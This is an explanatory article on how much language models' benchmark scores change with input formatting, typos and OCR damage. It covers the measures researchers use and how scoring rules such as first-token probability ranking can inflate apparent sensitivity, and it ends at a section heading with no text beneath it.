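# How Sensitive Language Models Are to Input Formatting, and Why Some Degrade More Than Others

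## What is a formatting change, and how does it reach the model?

Format sensitivity is how much a language model's answers or scores change when the form of the input changes but the task does not. A language model is a computer system that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on very large ones. The same exam question can be neatly typed, wrapped in the braces and quotation marks of a data file, or copied from a bad scan with a few letters wrong. A model sometimes answers these versions differently, even though most people would give the same answer to each.

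Formatting matters when researchers rank models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Whoever runs a benchmark has to choose a format for the questions, and if that choice changes one model's score more than another's, the ranking partly reflects the format. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that the order of two models could reverse when only the format changed. Formatting also matters to anyone who uses a model to read paper documents, because a contract or an old report usually reaches the model through conversion software, which makes mistakes.

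### From a prompt to an answer

A prompt is the text that a user or program sends to a model. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) explains that the model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The system picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for each further word of the answer.

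A language model can answer questions just by predicting the next word. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. Training text includes many FAQ lists in which an answer follows such a label, so "Charles" is a probable next word, and then "Darwin". The label "A:" contains no information about Darwin, but it affects the prediction by making the prompt resemble places in the training text where an answer came next. The simplest reason formatting can matter is that the prediction depends on everything in the prompt, including punctuation and line breaks, and the basic calculation doesn't separate formatting from content.

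Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and the training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion). The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Sclar and colleagues saw this when they had models write short passages. The models often gave an answer and then made up a new test item, so the researchers kept only the output up to the first line break. Instruction tuning trains a base model further on examples of instructions and good responses, which number in the hundreds of thousands according to Jurafsky and Martin. The assistants that most people use have all been instruction-tuned.

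### Templates and worked examples

A template is the fixed frame into which a benchmark or a program drops each question. Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar of such frames, and it is a useful way to see how many choices hide in one. The basic unit is a field, which they write as

`f(d) s <text>`

Here *d* is a descriptor such as "Passage", *s* is a separator such as a colon and a space, *f* is a rule for capital letters, and `<text>` is the slot for the data. More punctuation joins one field to the next, as in `Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>`. For multiple-choice options, the grammar also has six numbering styles, including 1, A and Roman numerals, and six ways to wrap the number, such as (A) or [A]. These two choices alone give thirty-six ways to label an option.

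The grammar also separates format from wording. It allows "Passage" to become "PASSAGE" but not "Text", because a synonym might shift the meaning. It rules out a line break between a descriptor and its text when the fields themselves share a line, because few people would write that layout. The remaining formats are ones that an ordinary user might plausibly choose without adversarial intent.

Many prompts also contain worked examples. In their study of GPT-3, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI called a prompt with no examples zero-shot, one with a single example one-shot, and one with several few-shot (recounted in AI Engineer's *prompting and in context learning*). The prompts that Sclar and colleagues built start with the instruction, followed by the solved examples and then the new question with its answer field empty. Every item uses the same template, so a small change to the template repeats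 in each one. In a five-shot prompt with two fields per item, changing the separator affects twelve places, because the new question has two fields as well.

### Tokens

"Word" has been a simplification so far. A model takes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the component that cuts text into them is the tokenizer. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows the cut for "tiktoken is great!" with one of the company's tokenizers, which yields six pieces:

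`t` · `ik` · `token` · ` is` · ` great` · `!`

Each space is grouped with the word that follows it. Each token has a number in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The model receives these numbers, not the letters, and uses each one to look up a vector, a long list of values that represents the token in all later steps.

Byte-pair encoding, the most common way to build a vocabulary, starts from single characters. It finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. As a result, frequent words become single tokens, while rare strings remain split into several. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer built from web pages full of the misspelling "teh" is more likely to keep it as one token than a tokenizer built from edited prose.

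Most misspellings are too rare for that. Altıntaş and colleagues ran the word "doctor" and the typo "doctro" through several public tokenizers, with these results:

| Tokenizer | Clean word | Misspelled word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama-3.2 (Meta) | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT (Google) | doctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 (Google) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

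A person sees two swapped letters in the typo, but GPT-4o's tokenizer turns it into two tokens, neither of which is the single token for "doctor". The model can recover the intended word only if its training or the rest of the sentence links those tokens to it. ByT5 works on bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, so it receives the same six symbols with two swapped. Sometimes the fragments are also misleading. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", a single token, whose misspelling "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg".

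Formatting changes can also alter the tokens of correctly spelled text. Altıntaş and colleagues note that many current tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, and the tokenizer of Google's Gemma-2 has further ones for "Hello" with a capital. So when a template's "Answer" becomes "ANSWER", or the space after a colon is dropped, the model may receive different token numbers and look up different vectors. The answer may still stay the same, since training can teach a model to treat the variants alike.

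### One question in four forms

*TokSuite* includes a question about the largest planet in the Solar System. Here it is in a plain template:

```
Question: The largest planet in the Solar System is
1. Jupiter
2. Earth
3. Saturn
4. Mars
Answer:
```

With other separators and capitals:

```
QUESTION - The largest planet in the Solar System is || 1) Jupiter || 2) Earth || 3) Saturn || 4) Mars || ANSWER -
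```

As JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data:

```
{"question": "The largest planet in the Solar System is",
 "options": {"1": "Jupiter", "2": "Earth", "3": "Saturn", "4": "Mars"}}
```

And as it might come out of optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of an image of text into machine-readable text:

```
Question: The largest planet in the Solar System is
l. Jupiter
2. Earth
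3. Satum
4. Mars
Answer:
```

In the last version, the software misread the digit 1 as a lowercase L and the "rn" in "Saturn" as an m.

The dashes, the capitals and the JSON are all template changes, which alter the format around the question but leave the question itself intact. The scanned version has character noise, meaning wrong, missing, added or swapped characters. Hurried typing produces this noise as readily as scanning does.

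Longer documents can also suffer structure loss, where line breaks, headings, tables or reading order disappear or get scrambled while most of the words survive. If software converting a two-column page into a single stream of text reads straight across the gap, each line of output joins half a sentence on the left to half of another on the right. A table of yearly figures can lose its header row, leaving no way to tell which year each figure belongs to. Markup guards against some of this loss by using symbols to show a document's structure, such as the number sign that opens a heading in Markdown or the tags in HTML.

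OCR can cause structure loss as well as character noise, because the term now covers more than recognizing letters. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also includes extracting tables, formulas and charts, and recovering the reading order. The paper studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant passages in a store of documents and pastes them into the prompt. When the documents are scans, OCR errors can spoil both the search and the answer. The paper divides these errors into semantic noise, where the software gets the content wrong, and formatting noise, such as stray commands for bold type or a table that arrives in HTML instead of Markdown. Formatting noise is close to a template change, since the content stays the same, but it affects the document rather than the template around the question.

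### Decoration and information

Some formatting is only decorative. Replacing the colon in the planet question with a dash leaves a careful reader with everything needed to answer it. Other formatting carries part of the message, and a conversion that drops it makes the task harder for people as well as models. One way to tell the two apart is whether two originals with different right answers could turn into the same text. If they could, no reader of that text can be right about both.

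Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ParseBench*, a benchmark for document converters from the makers of the converter LlamaParse. A page shows $49.99 with a line through it, followed by $39.99. A converter that ignores the line outputs two prices side by side, and the output would be identical if the second price were crossed out instead. A reader might guess that the later price is the current one and would often be right, but can't determine the price from the text alone. The paper's warning that H₂O without its subscript becomes an opaque identifier is less convincing, because "H2O" has one familiar meaning, and *TokSuite* uses exactly that string as the right answer to a question about water. Flattening x² to x2 is a more serious loss, because x2 is also a common name for a variable.

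Some character errors are easy to repair, while others are hard to notice. "Satum" is easy to correct to "Saturn" because there is no planet called Satum. But when OCR misreads a 6 as an 8, a common error according to *ParseBench*, the resulting invoice total still looks valid.

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, tried to measure how much a reader could still recover after such a loss. They took 84 real policy documents in which the author had marked some requirements in red or with a highlighter, and set the task of listing the marked requirements. To test whether the words alone were enough, they trained a simple classifier on the text without its formatting. It reached an AUC of 0.664, where AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a marked requirement above an unmarked one, and random guessing would score 0.5. A rule that looked for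 urgent words scored 0.508. Zhao and colleagues call 0.664 a ceiling for any method that cannot see the formatting. That claim is too strong, because a better classifier might get more out of the wording, but the low score is good evidence that most of the information the task needed was in the color.

They then gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the documents in several conversions. They scored its answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked requirements the model found with the share of its picks that were correct. The model scored 0.690 with the visual cues written out as tags, 0.150 with the output of Docling, a widely used open-source converter, and 0.075 with plain text. On Docling's output it wrongly listed 4.3 percent of the unmarked requirements, compared with 1.1 percent when it had the tags, while on plain text it listed very few requirements, right or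 wrong.

Whether a mark carries information depends on the document and the question. When Zhao and colleagues removed one kind of mark at a time, only color and highlighting made a difference. Removing bold made no difference because authors who bold every heading and defined term don't single anything out, but in a financial report bold may identify the total. Removing strikethrough made no difference either, although the example of the two prices depends on it entirely. So when a model scores lower on a converted document, the model may be at fault for handling unfamiliar text poorly, the conversion may have destroyed information, or both.

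## How is format sensitivity measured?

Nearly every measure of format sensitivity starts from the same experiment. A researcher writes each test question in several formats, runs the model on all of them and marks the answers. Writing 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a grid with a row for each question and a column for each format. Here are two invented grids, one for model A and one for model B:

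| Question | A, format 1 | A, format 2 | A, format 3 | B, format 1 | B, format 2 | B, format 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each model gets six of its twelve answers right. Model A does worse with each new format. Model B scores 50% in every format. It always gets question 1 right, but the other question it gets right changes with the format. Whether B counts as sensitive to formatting depends on whether we compare its overall scores or its answers to individual questions.

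### Measures built on accuracy

The spread is the best accuracy minus the worst over a set of formats p₁ to pₙ:

```
spread = max accuracy(pᵢ) − min accuracy(pᵢ)
```

Model A has a spread of 50 points and model B has a spread of zero. The spread shows how much a model's score could change with an arbitrary choice of format, but it depends on only two of the formats. It also misses the changes in B, because the gains and losses within each column cancel out.

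Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, used the standard deviation of accuracy over formats instead, where aᵢ is the accuracy in format i and ā is the average:

```
SD = √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² / n )
```

This comes to 20 points for A and zero for B. The standard deviation uses every format, so one very poor format affects it less than it affects the spread. If eleven formats give 80% and a twelfth gives 20%, the spread is 60 points and the standard deviation is 17.

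The drop compares each altered input with a clean one:

```
drop = accuracy(clean) − accuracy(altered)
```

If format 1 is the clean input, A drops by 25 points in format 2 and by 50 in format 3, while B doesn't drop at all. A negative drop means the change helped. The measure suits character noise, where there is an obvious original, better than a choice between Markdown and JSON, where neither is the original. Papers also differ in how they combine several drops into one number. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on deliberately altered benchmark questions, reports the largest drop within each group of changes. Its word-level group has six kinds of change and its padding group has three, so the word-level figure will tend to be larger even if the individual changes do equal harm on average.

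### Measures built on individual answers

To catch what happens in B, a measure has to follow each question across the formats. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, used consistency, the share of the N questions that get the same answer in formats a and b:

```
consistency(a, b) = (number of questions with the same answer in a and b) / N
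```

Consistency can be measured without an answer key, and a switch from one wrong answer to another counts as a change. The grids above record only whether each answer is right or wrong. On that coarser basis, two of A's formats agree on 67% of questions on average, and two of B's agree on 50%, so B now looks less consistent. Consistency does not measure the quality of the answers, so a model that picked option C every time would score 100%. With free-text answers, someone also has to decide whether two differently worded replies count as the same answer.

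A related measure, the Robust Relative score in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025), still uses the answer key. It counts the questions that a change turned from right to wrong or from wrong to right, then divides by N. Between formats 1 and 2, one of model B's answers becomes right and another becomes wrong, so it scores 0.5 although its drop is zero.

Romanou and colleagues went further and split the variance of the whole grid. Let Y be the 1 or 0 in each cell. The law of total variance says that

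```
Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question
```

The first part is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard, and the second is large when answers to the same question switch between right and wrong as its form changes. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

A question answered correctly in a share p of the formats has a variance of p(1 − p). In grid A, questions 1 and 4 never change, so their variance is 0, and questions 2 and 3 each have a variance of 2/9. The average over the four questions is 1/9. Half of all the cells are 1s, so the total variance is 1/4, and the brittleness score is 1/9 divided by 1/4, or 0.44. In grid B, three questions have a variance of 2/9, so the average is 1/6 and the score is 0.67, which makes B the more brittle model even though it has no spread.

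Because the brittleness score is a share of variance, it can be high for a model that rarely fails. If a third model got eleven of the twelve cells right, missing one question in one format, its score would be 0.73, higher than A's or B's, because that one miss would account for most of its small total variance. The score also depends on the number of formats. Over many questions, a model that answered by tossing a coin would average about 0.67 with three formats and 0.95 with twenty.

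The score also combines two kinds of change that matter to different people. Some formats may be worse overall, as in A, and some may only reshuffle which questions the model gets right, as in B. Of A's 0.44, 0.17 comes from the overall effect of format and 0.28 from reshuffling (the parts are rounded). All of B's 0.67 comes from reshuffling. Most reshuffling doesn't show up in a benchmark average, but it fully affects someone with only one question to ask.

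### Measuring probabilities instead of answers

A model can give the same answer in two formats and still come close to giving a different one. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, built an index to pick this up. They take N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, and collect the model's answer yⱼ to each. They then compute how probable each answer would have been under every other version:

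```
ψ = 1/(N(N−1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · | log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ) |
```

P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability of answer yⱼ given prompt xᵢ. Lⱼ is the number of tokens in yⱼ, and dividing by it stops long answers from dominating. The POSIX score for a dataset is the average of ψ over its prompts.

A model might answer the question about the largest planet with the single token "Jupiter", at a probability of 0.99 in the plain template and 0.55 in JSON. Every accuracy measure gives a sensitivity of zero because the answer is correct in both formats, but ψ is the natural logarithm of 0.99/0.55, about 0.59. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that the index rises when a model gives more different answers, spreads them more evenly, or gives answers that are further apart in meaning.

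POSIX ignores the correct answer, so a confidently wrong model can get an excellent score. It also needs the probability of answers the model did not give, which many companies don't provide for their closed models. And it can penalize a model for following the template. If one template labels the options with letters and another with numbers, a model that follows both will assign "B" a very low probability in the second template, and ψ will be high although nothing went wrong.

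### Whether the ranking of models survives

People who compare models often care less about the scores than about the order. Hua and colleagues rank K models under each format and compute Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of formats, where dₖ is the change in model k's rank:

```
ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dₖ² / ( K(K² − 1) )
```

They then average ρ over all pairs of formats. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order in every format, and −1 means the order reverses completely. Models A and B from the grids show a complete reversal, since A leads by 25 points in format 1 and trails by 25 in format 3.

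Swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation by the same amount whether their scores are nearly tied or far apart. A swap also has a larger effect when there are fewer models. If two neighbors trade places, ρ falls to 0.80 among four models but only to 0.96 among seven. Averages from studies with different numbers of models are therefore hard to compare.

### Finding the best and worst formats cheaply

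Measuring the spread requires finding the best and worst formats, but there are too many formats to try them all. Running 320 formats on a test of 2,500 questions would take 800,000 model calls. Sclar and colleagues wrote a program called FormatSpread to find the two extremes with far fewer calls.

It starts from a task's original format and draws variants with the same structure from the grammar described earlier. If the original uses the same separator in two places, both must change together. When the options change from A, B, C to I, II, III, the program also edits the instruction to refer to the new labels.

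The search treats the formats like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler with limited money wants to find the best machine without wasting many coins on the bad ones. For each format, the program keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that shows which accuracies are plausible given the results so far:

```
Beta(α + right answers, β + wrong answers)
```

Here α and β encode a starting guess. The curve is wide at first and narrows as results come in. The program chooses which format to test by Thompson sampling. In each round, it draws one random value from every curve, runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions (20 in the main comparison), and updates that format's curve. A format with poor results rarely produces the highest draw, so the program soon stops testing it. It still occasionally tests formats with few results, because their curves are wide.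 After half the budget, the program keeps the existing curves but switches to picking the lowest draw to find the worst format.

Sclar and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with simpler methods on 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 calls. Thompson sampling estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value. Dividing the calls equally, which gives each format only 160 questions, came within 4 points. A method that adds a bonus to the estimated accuracy of formats it has tried less came within 11.

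Small changes to a format give a search almost no guidance, so the more obvious approach of starting with one format and repeatedly improving it is unlikely to work well. That approach requires similar formats to have similar accuracies. Sclar and colleagues tested this with chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about 32 percent of the chains for multiple-choice tasks and 34 percent for other tasks, close to the one third expected if the three accuracies were in random order.

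### What makes a comparison between models unfair

A model that scores 27% on a test with four options per question is already close to guessing, so scrambling the questions can't lower its score much. This floor effect makes the model look steady. It may explain a surprising result in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which tested 23 models with reworded questions. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Large models may be more fragile, or small models may have had less accuracy to lose, and the size of the drop alone isn't enough to tell which.

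Very easy questions create a ceiling effect at the other end, because models tend to find them easy in any format. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six datasets in 24 configurations, which varied the wording, worked examples and sampling settings, and added stray characters. A question counted as consistent only if all 24 answers matched. Accuracy alone explained 92.4 percent of the variation in consistency. On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the models scored 95 to 97 percent and were consistent on 81 to 94 percent of reviews.

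Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 33 to 54 percent, the consistency a model with the same accuracy would reach if it had an equal and independent chance of success on every review each time. A model can easily beat that baseline because some reviews are harder than others. If it always got the same 95 reviews right and the same five wrong, for example, it would be perfectly consistent. A better test compares models with nearly the same accuracy, so that accuracy can't explain a large difference in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two open models from OpenAI were within a point of each other in accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78 percent of questions and gpt-oss-20b on only 56 percent.

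Starting points matter for drops too. In Romanou and colleagues' data, typos cost GPT-5 and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B exactly the same amount, 9.32 points. GPT-5 started at 74.0% and the Llama model at 43.5%. Some papers therefore report the relative drop:

```
relative drop = (accuracy(clean) − accuracy(altered)) / accuracy(clean)
```

By this measure, GPT-5 lost 13 percent of its accuracy and Llama 3.1 8B lost 21 percent. If the questions have four options, guessing would earn about 25 percent, so it may be fairer to measure how much of its accuracy above that level each model lost. That loss would be 19 percent for GPT-5 and about half for the Llama model. The choice of measure can therefore make the two models look equally fragile or very different.

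Testing more formats can only widen the spread. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17 percent of tasks. The standard deviation does not automatically grow with the number of formats. On one science exam, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same standard deviation and rank correlation from 12 templates as from more than 100.

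Choosing the extremes after seeing the results also makes differences look more statistically significant than they are. He et al. tested whether the difference between the best and worst of four formats could be due to chance. Any of twelve ordered pairs of formats could have been the best and worst, so a cautious p-value threshold is about 0.004 (0.05/12) instead of the usual 0.05. Most of their p-values were below 0.001, but two of the seven for GPT-4 Turbo (0.027 and 0.055) were above the cautious threshold.

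### Telling format effects from random variation

Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so running the same prompt twice can give two different answers. Suppose that, whatever the format, a model always gives the same answers to 80 questions in a 100-question test and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 20. Its accuracy then has a standard deviation of 2.2 points from run to run. Running the test once in each format will give an average spread between the best and worst scores of about 2.5 points with two formats and about 7 points with ten, even though the format has no effect.

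Researchers often try to make results repeatable by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found that this doesn't make results fully repeatable. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the type and number of chips and on how many prompts the system processes together. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks. In one of their examples, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, but on another setup "know" came first. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the output can then differ too.

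Yuan and colleagues ran the same models with greedy decoding on twelve hardware setups. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes long chains of reasoning, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 points. The contest has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by more than 3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. More precise arithmetic removed the variation on the contest, but users of a commercial model can't control the hardware or whose prompts share it with theirs. A more recent test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) changed only the batch, the set of prompts processed together. One of the four batches gave an answer that differed from the original at the 58th token, which shows that the effect can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

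This is a problem for the brittleness score, because Romanou and colleagues ran each question only once in each form. With repeated runs, the variance has three parts:

```
Var(Y) = between questions + between formats of a question + between runs of the same prompt
```

The last two parts can't be distinguished from a single run. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their format part as an upper bound. The overestimate can differ between models, so even the ranking of two models by brittleness could partly reflect which one varies more from run to run.

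Researchers can measure the noise by repeating some runs without changing anything. *ReJump* (2025) divides the standard deviation over prompts by the standard deviation over random seeds, the starting numbers for the random choices. A ratio near 1 means that changing the prompt moves the result no more than running it again. But the paper calculated each standard deviation from only three values, so a ratio above 4 would occur about one time in twenty even if prompts made no difference. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) made the same comparison for models that call software tools and found that the prompt's surface form affected scores more than reruns did. Format effects can therefore exceed the noise, but researchers have to measure the noise on the same model and test.

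Comparing formats question by question and averaging over several runs make it easier to distinguish a real difference from chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At around 50% accuracy, their scores must differ by 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing the results problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies when comparing one model's scores in two formats.

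Adding questions helps less than one might expect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, models the uncertainty of an average score. Leaving out the terms for temperature and for the choice of model, the formula for N questions, V prompt versions and R runs is

```
Var(average) = question/N + prompt/V + (question × prompt)/(N·V) + run/(N·V·R)
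```

Each name stands for the variance from that source. The prompt term has no N in it, so if one format lowers a model's accuracy across the board, adding a thousand questions in that format gives a more precise estimate of the lowered accuracy but doesn't correct it. On MMLU, Messing found that the prompt terms made up 2.7 percent of the uncertainty, with accuracy between 83.9 and 85.3 percent over four prompt versions. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance to changes in the prompt. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Messing kept the answer format fixed and measured the uncertainty of an average, in which changes in individual answers largely cancel out. The brittleness score counts every flipped answer, and the prompt changes behind it include heavy typos.

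## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Most measures of format sensitivity depend on a rule that marks each of the model's replies right or wrong. If the rule marks some styles of reply more reliably than others, and the template affects the style, measured accuracy will change with the template even when the model picks the same option every time.

### Three ways to mark an answer

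Probability ranking takes the option label (A, B, C or D, say) with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer and ignores the written reply. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Look at the Text* that this suited older models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their text was hard to interpret.

In pattern matching, the model writes its reply and the scorer then searches it for a fixed pattern, such as a letter after "Answer:". The strictest version, exact match, requires the whole reply to equal the reference answer after minor cleanup.

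In the third method, another language model, the judge, reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the reference answer.

Suppose a model answers the question about the largest planet with "The largest planet is Jupiter", and the answer key has option 1. Pattern matching that looks for a digit finds none and marks the reply wrong. Probability ranking can also fail, because the most probable first token was "The" and the digits 1 to 4 shared very little probability. If 2 got more of it than 1, the recorded answer is Earth. A judge can see that Jupiter is option 1. If the template now ends with "Reply with a number only" and the model writes "1", all three methods mark it right. Pattern matching and probability ranking could therefore show a change in accuracy even though the model chose Jupiter both times.

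Scoring can also penalize correct free-text answers. Hua and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Fifty years" when the reference is "50 years". A common score based on shared words gives this half marks. Tests that require an exact quotation from a contract have the same problem, since a model can find the right clause but drop a comma.

The scoring method can have a large effect. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. Gemma-7b scored 30.2% when its answers were taken from first-token probabilities and 50.8% when a trained classifier read its text. The two methods disagreed on 56.8% of questions, partly because Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:". Using the third token instead helped only slightly. For Mistral-7b, which usually began with the letter, the methods disagreed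 on 10.2% of questions and both gave a score of about 53%. They also found that first-token answers were more sensitive to prompt format than text answers were.

### Replacing the rules with a judge

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of the first two methods, which they call heuristic. They tested four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of school science (ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The other three asked for free answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics problems (MATH) and short facts (SimpleQA).

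The researchers used GPT-4o to help write twelve templates for each benchmark, except that the multiple-choice benchmarks shared one set. They scored the answers with the usual heuristic and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. SimpleQA has no standard heuristic, so they scored it only with the judge.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under probability ranking ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, which can't be right, because twelve values with a standard deviation of 0.005 can differ by about 0.025 at most. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

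The low end of the first range is no better than guessing. A model that can score 0.90 probably still knows the science when the template changes. Five of the twelve templates ask for the choice inside a phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so comparing the probabilities of the option labels at that position reveals little about its answer. This may explain the low scores, but it is a guess, because the paper doesn't break the results down by template. Qwen2 was the one open model whose heuristic scores on ARC-Challenge did not vary much more than its judged scores, so probability ranking doesn't always fail on these templates.

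The judge also made the ranking of the models steadier. These are the average rank correlations between templates:

| Benchmark | Heuristic | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

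(For NarrativeQA under the heuristic, the paper's text has 0.40 where its table has 0.59.)

The middle column is the fair comparison because the heuristic results on the multiple-choice tests cover only the four open models. Adding the three closed models raises the correlation for a reason unrelated to scoring. On ARC-Challenge, the closed models were all ahead of the open ones on average. If they stayed ahead in every template, the correlation over all seven would average 0.75 even if the order within each group were random. Under the same assumption on GPQA, a correlation of 0.50 among the open models and a fixed order among the closed ones would give 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. So the judge made the ranking of the open models on GPQA more consistent across templates, but it remained rather unstable.

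Carefully written rules can work as well as a judge. The heuristic for MATH, which simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, gave about the same low variation and stable ranking as the judge.

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models to see whether newer ones were just less sensitive to formatting. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B fell from 14 points to 2, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. For the first Mistral-7B, the deviation fell from 4 points to 1. This is fairly good evidence that fragile scoring caused part of the sensitivity reported in some early studies, but it doesn't show how much, since those studies used other templates and tasks.

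### Answers that change under a steady average

To check the judge, three students marked 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions in each of the twelve templates. Gemma-2 supplied the multiple-choice answers and GPT-4.1-mini the rest. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

The same data show how many questions received one verdict, right or wrong, in all twelve templates:

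| Benchmark | Same verdict in all twelve templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |

Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly moved between templates, yet 7 of the 50 questions were marked correct under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, this happened for 24 of 50 questions (48%), though with so small a sample the true figure could be 14 percentage points higher or lower. People marked the answers, so a rigid scoring rule can't have caused these changes. Hua and colleagues read the figures as further evidence that templates barely matter, but they support the opposite view at least as well.

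These changes don't show up in the average, as with the invented model B. Some of the flips are probably close to guesses, since GPQA is very hard for a model of Gemma-2's size and a small change can alter a guess. The MATH figure is also hard to interpret because the worked examples changed along with the template. But these verdicts don't count switches from one wrong answer to another.

The templates also limit the conclusion. They reword the instruction, relabel the options and vary the requested form of the reply. For NarrativeQA they also change the tone, and one template is written like a game show. None of them adds typing or scanning errors or scrambles a document's structure. Damage like that can remove information the model needs, such as a table header, and better scoring can't make up for the loss.

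Wang and colleagues tested typos with both first-token scoring and their text classifier. They altered each question four times and computed the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if all four agree and 0.81 if one differs. With letter typos, Gemma-7b averaged 0.60 by first token and 0.40 by text, so scoring accounted for about a third of its apparent instability. An average of 0.40 would result if one answer in four differed on half the questions and all four agreed on the rest. Some of that 0.40 may come from the option order, which the researchers also shuffled. For Mistral-7b, the text answers varied very slightly more than the first-token answers (0.34 against 0.32).

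So some of the sensitivity still needs an explanation based on the model itself. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (April 2026) attempts one by treating the model as a mathematical function and using a Taylor expansion, which approximates how much a function's output changes when its input changes slightly.

### Why another study found ranking steadier

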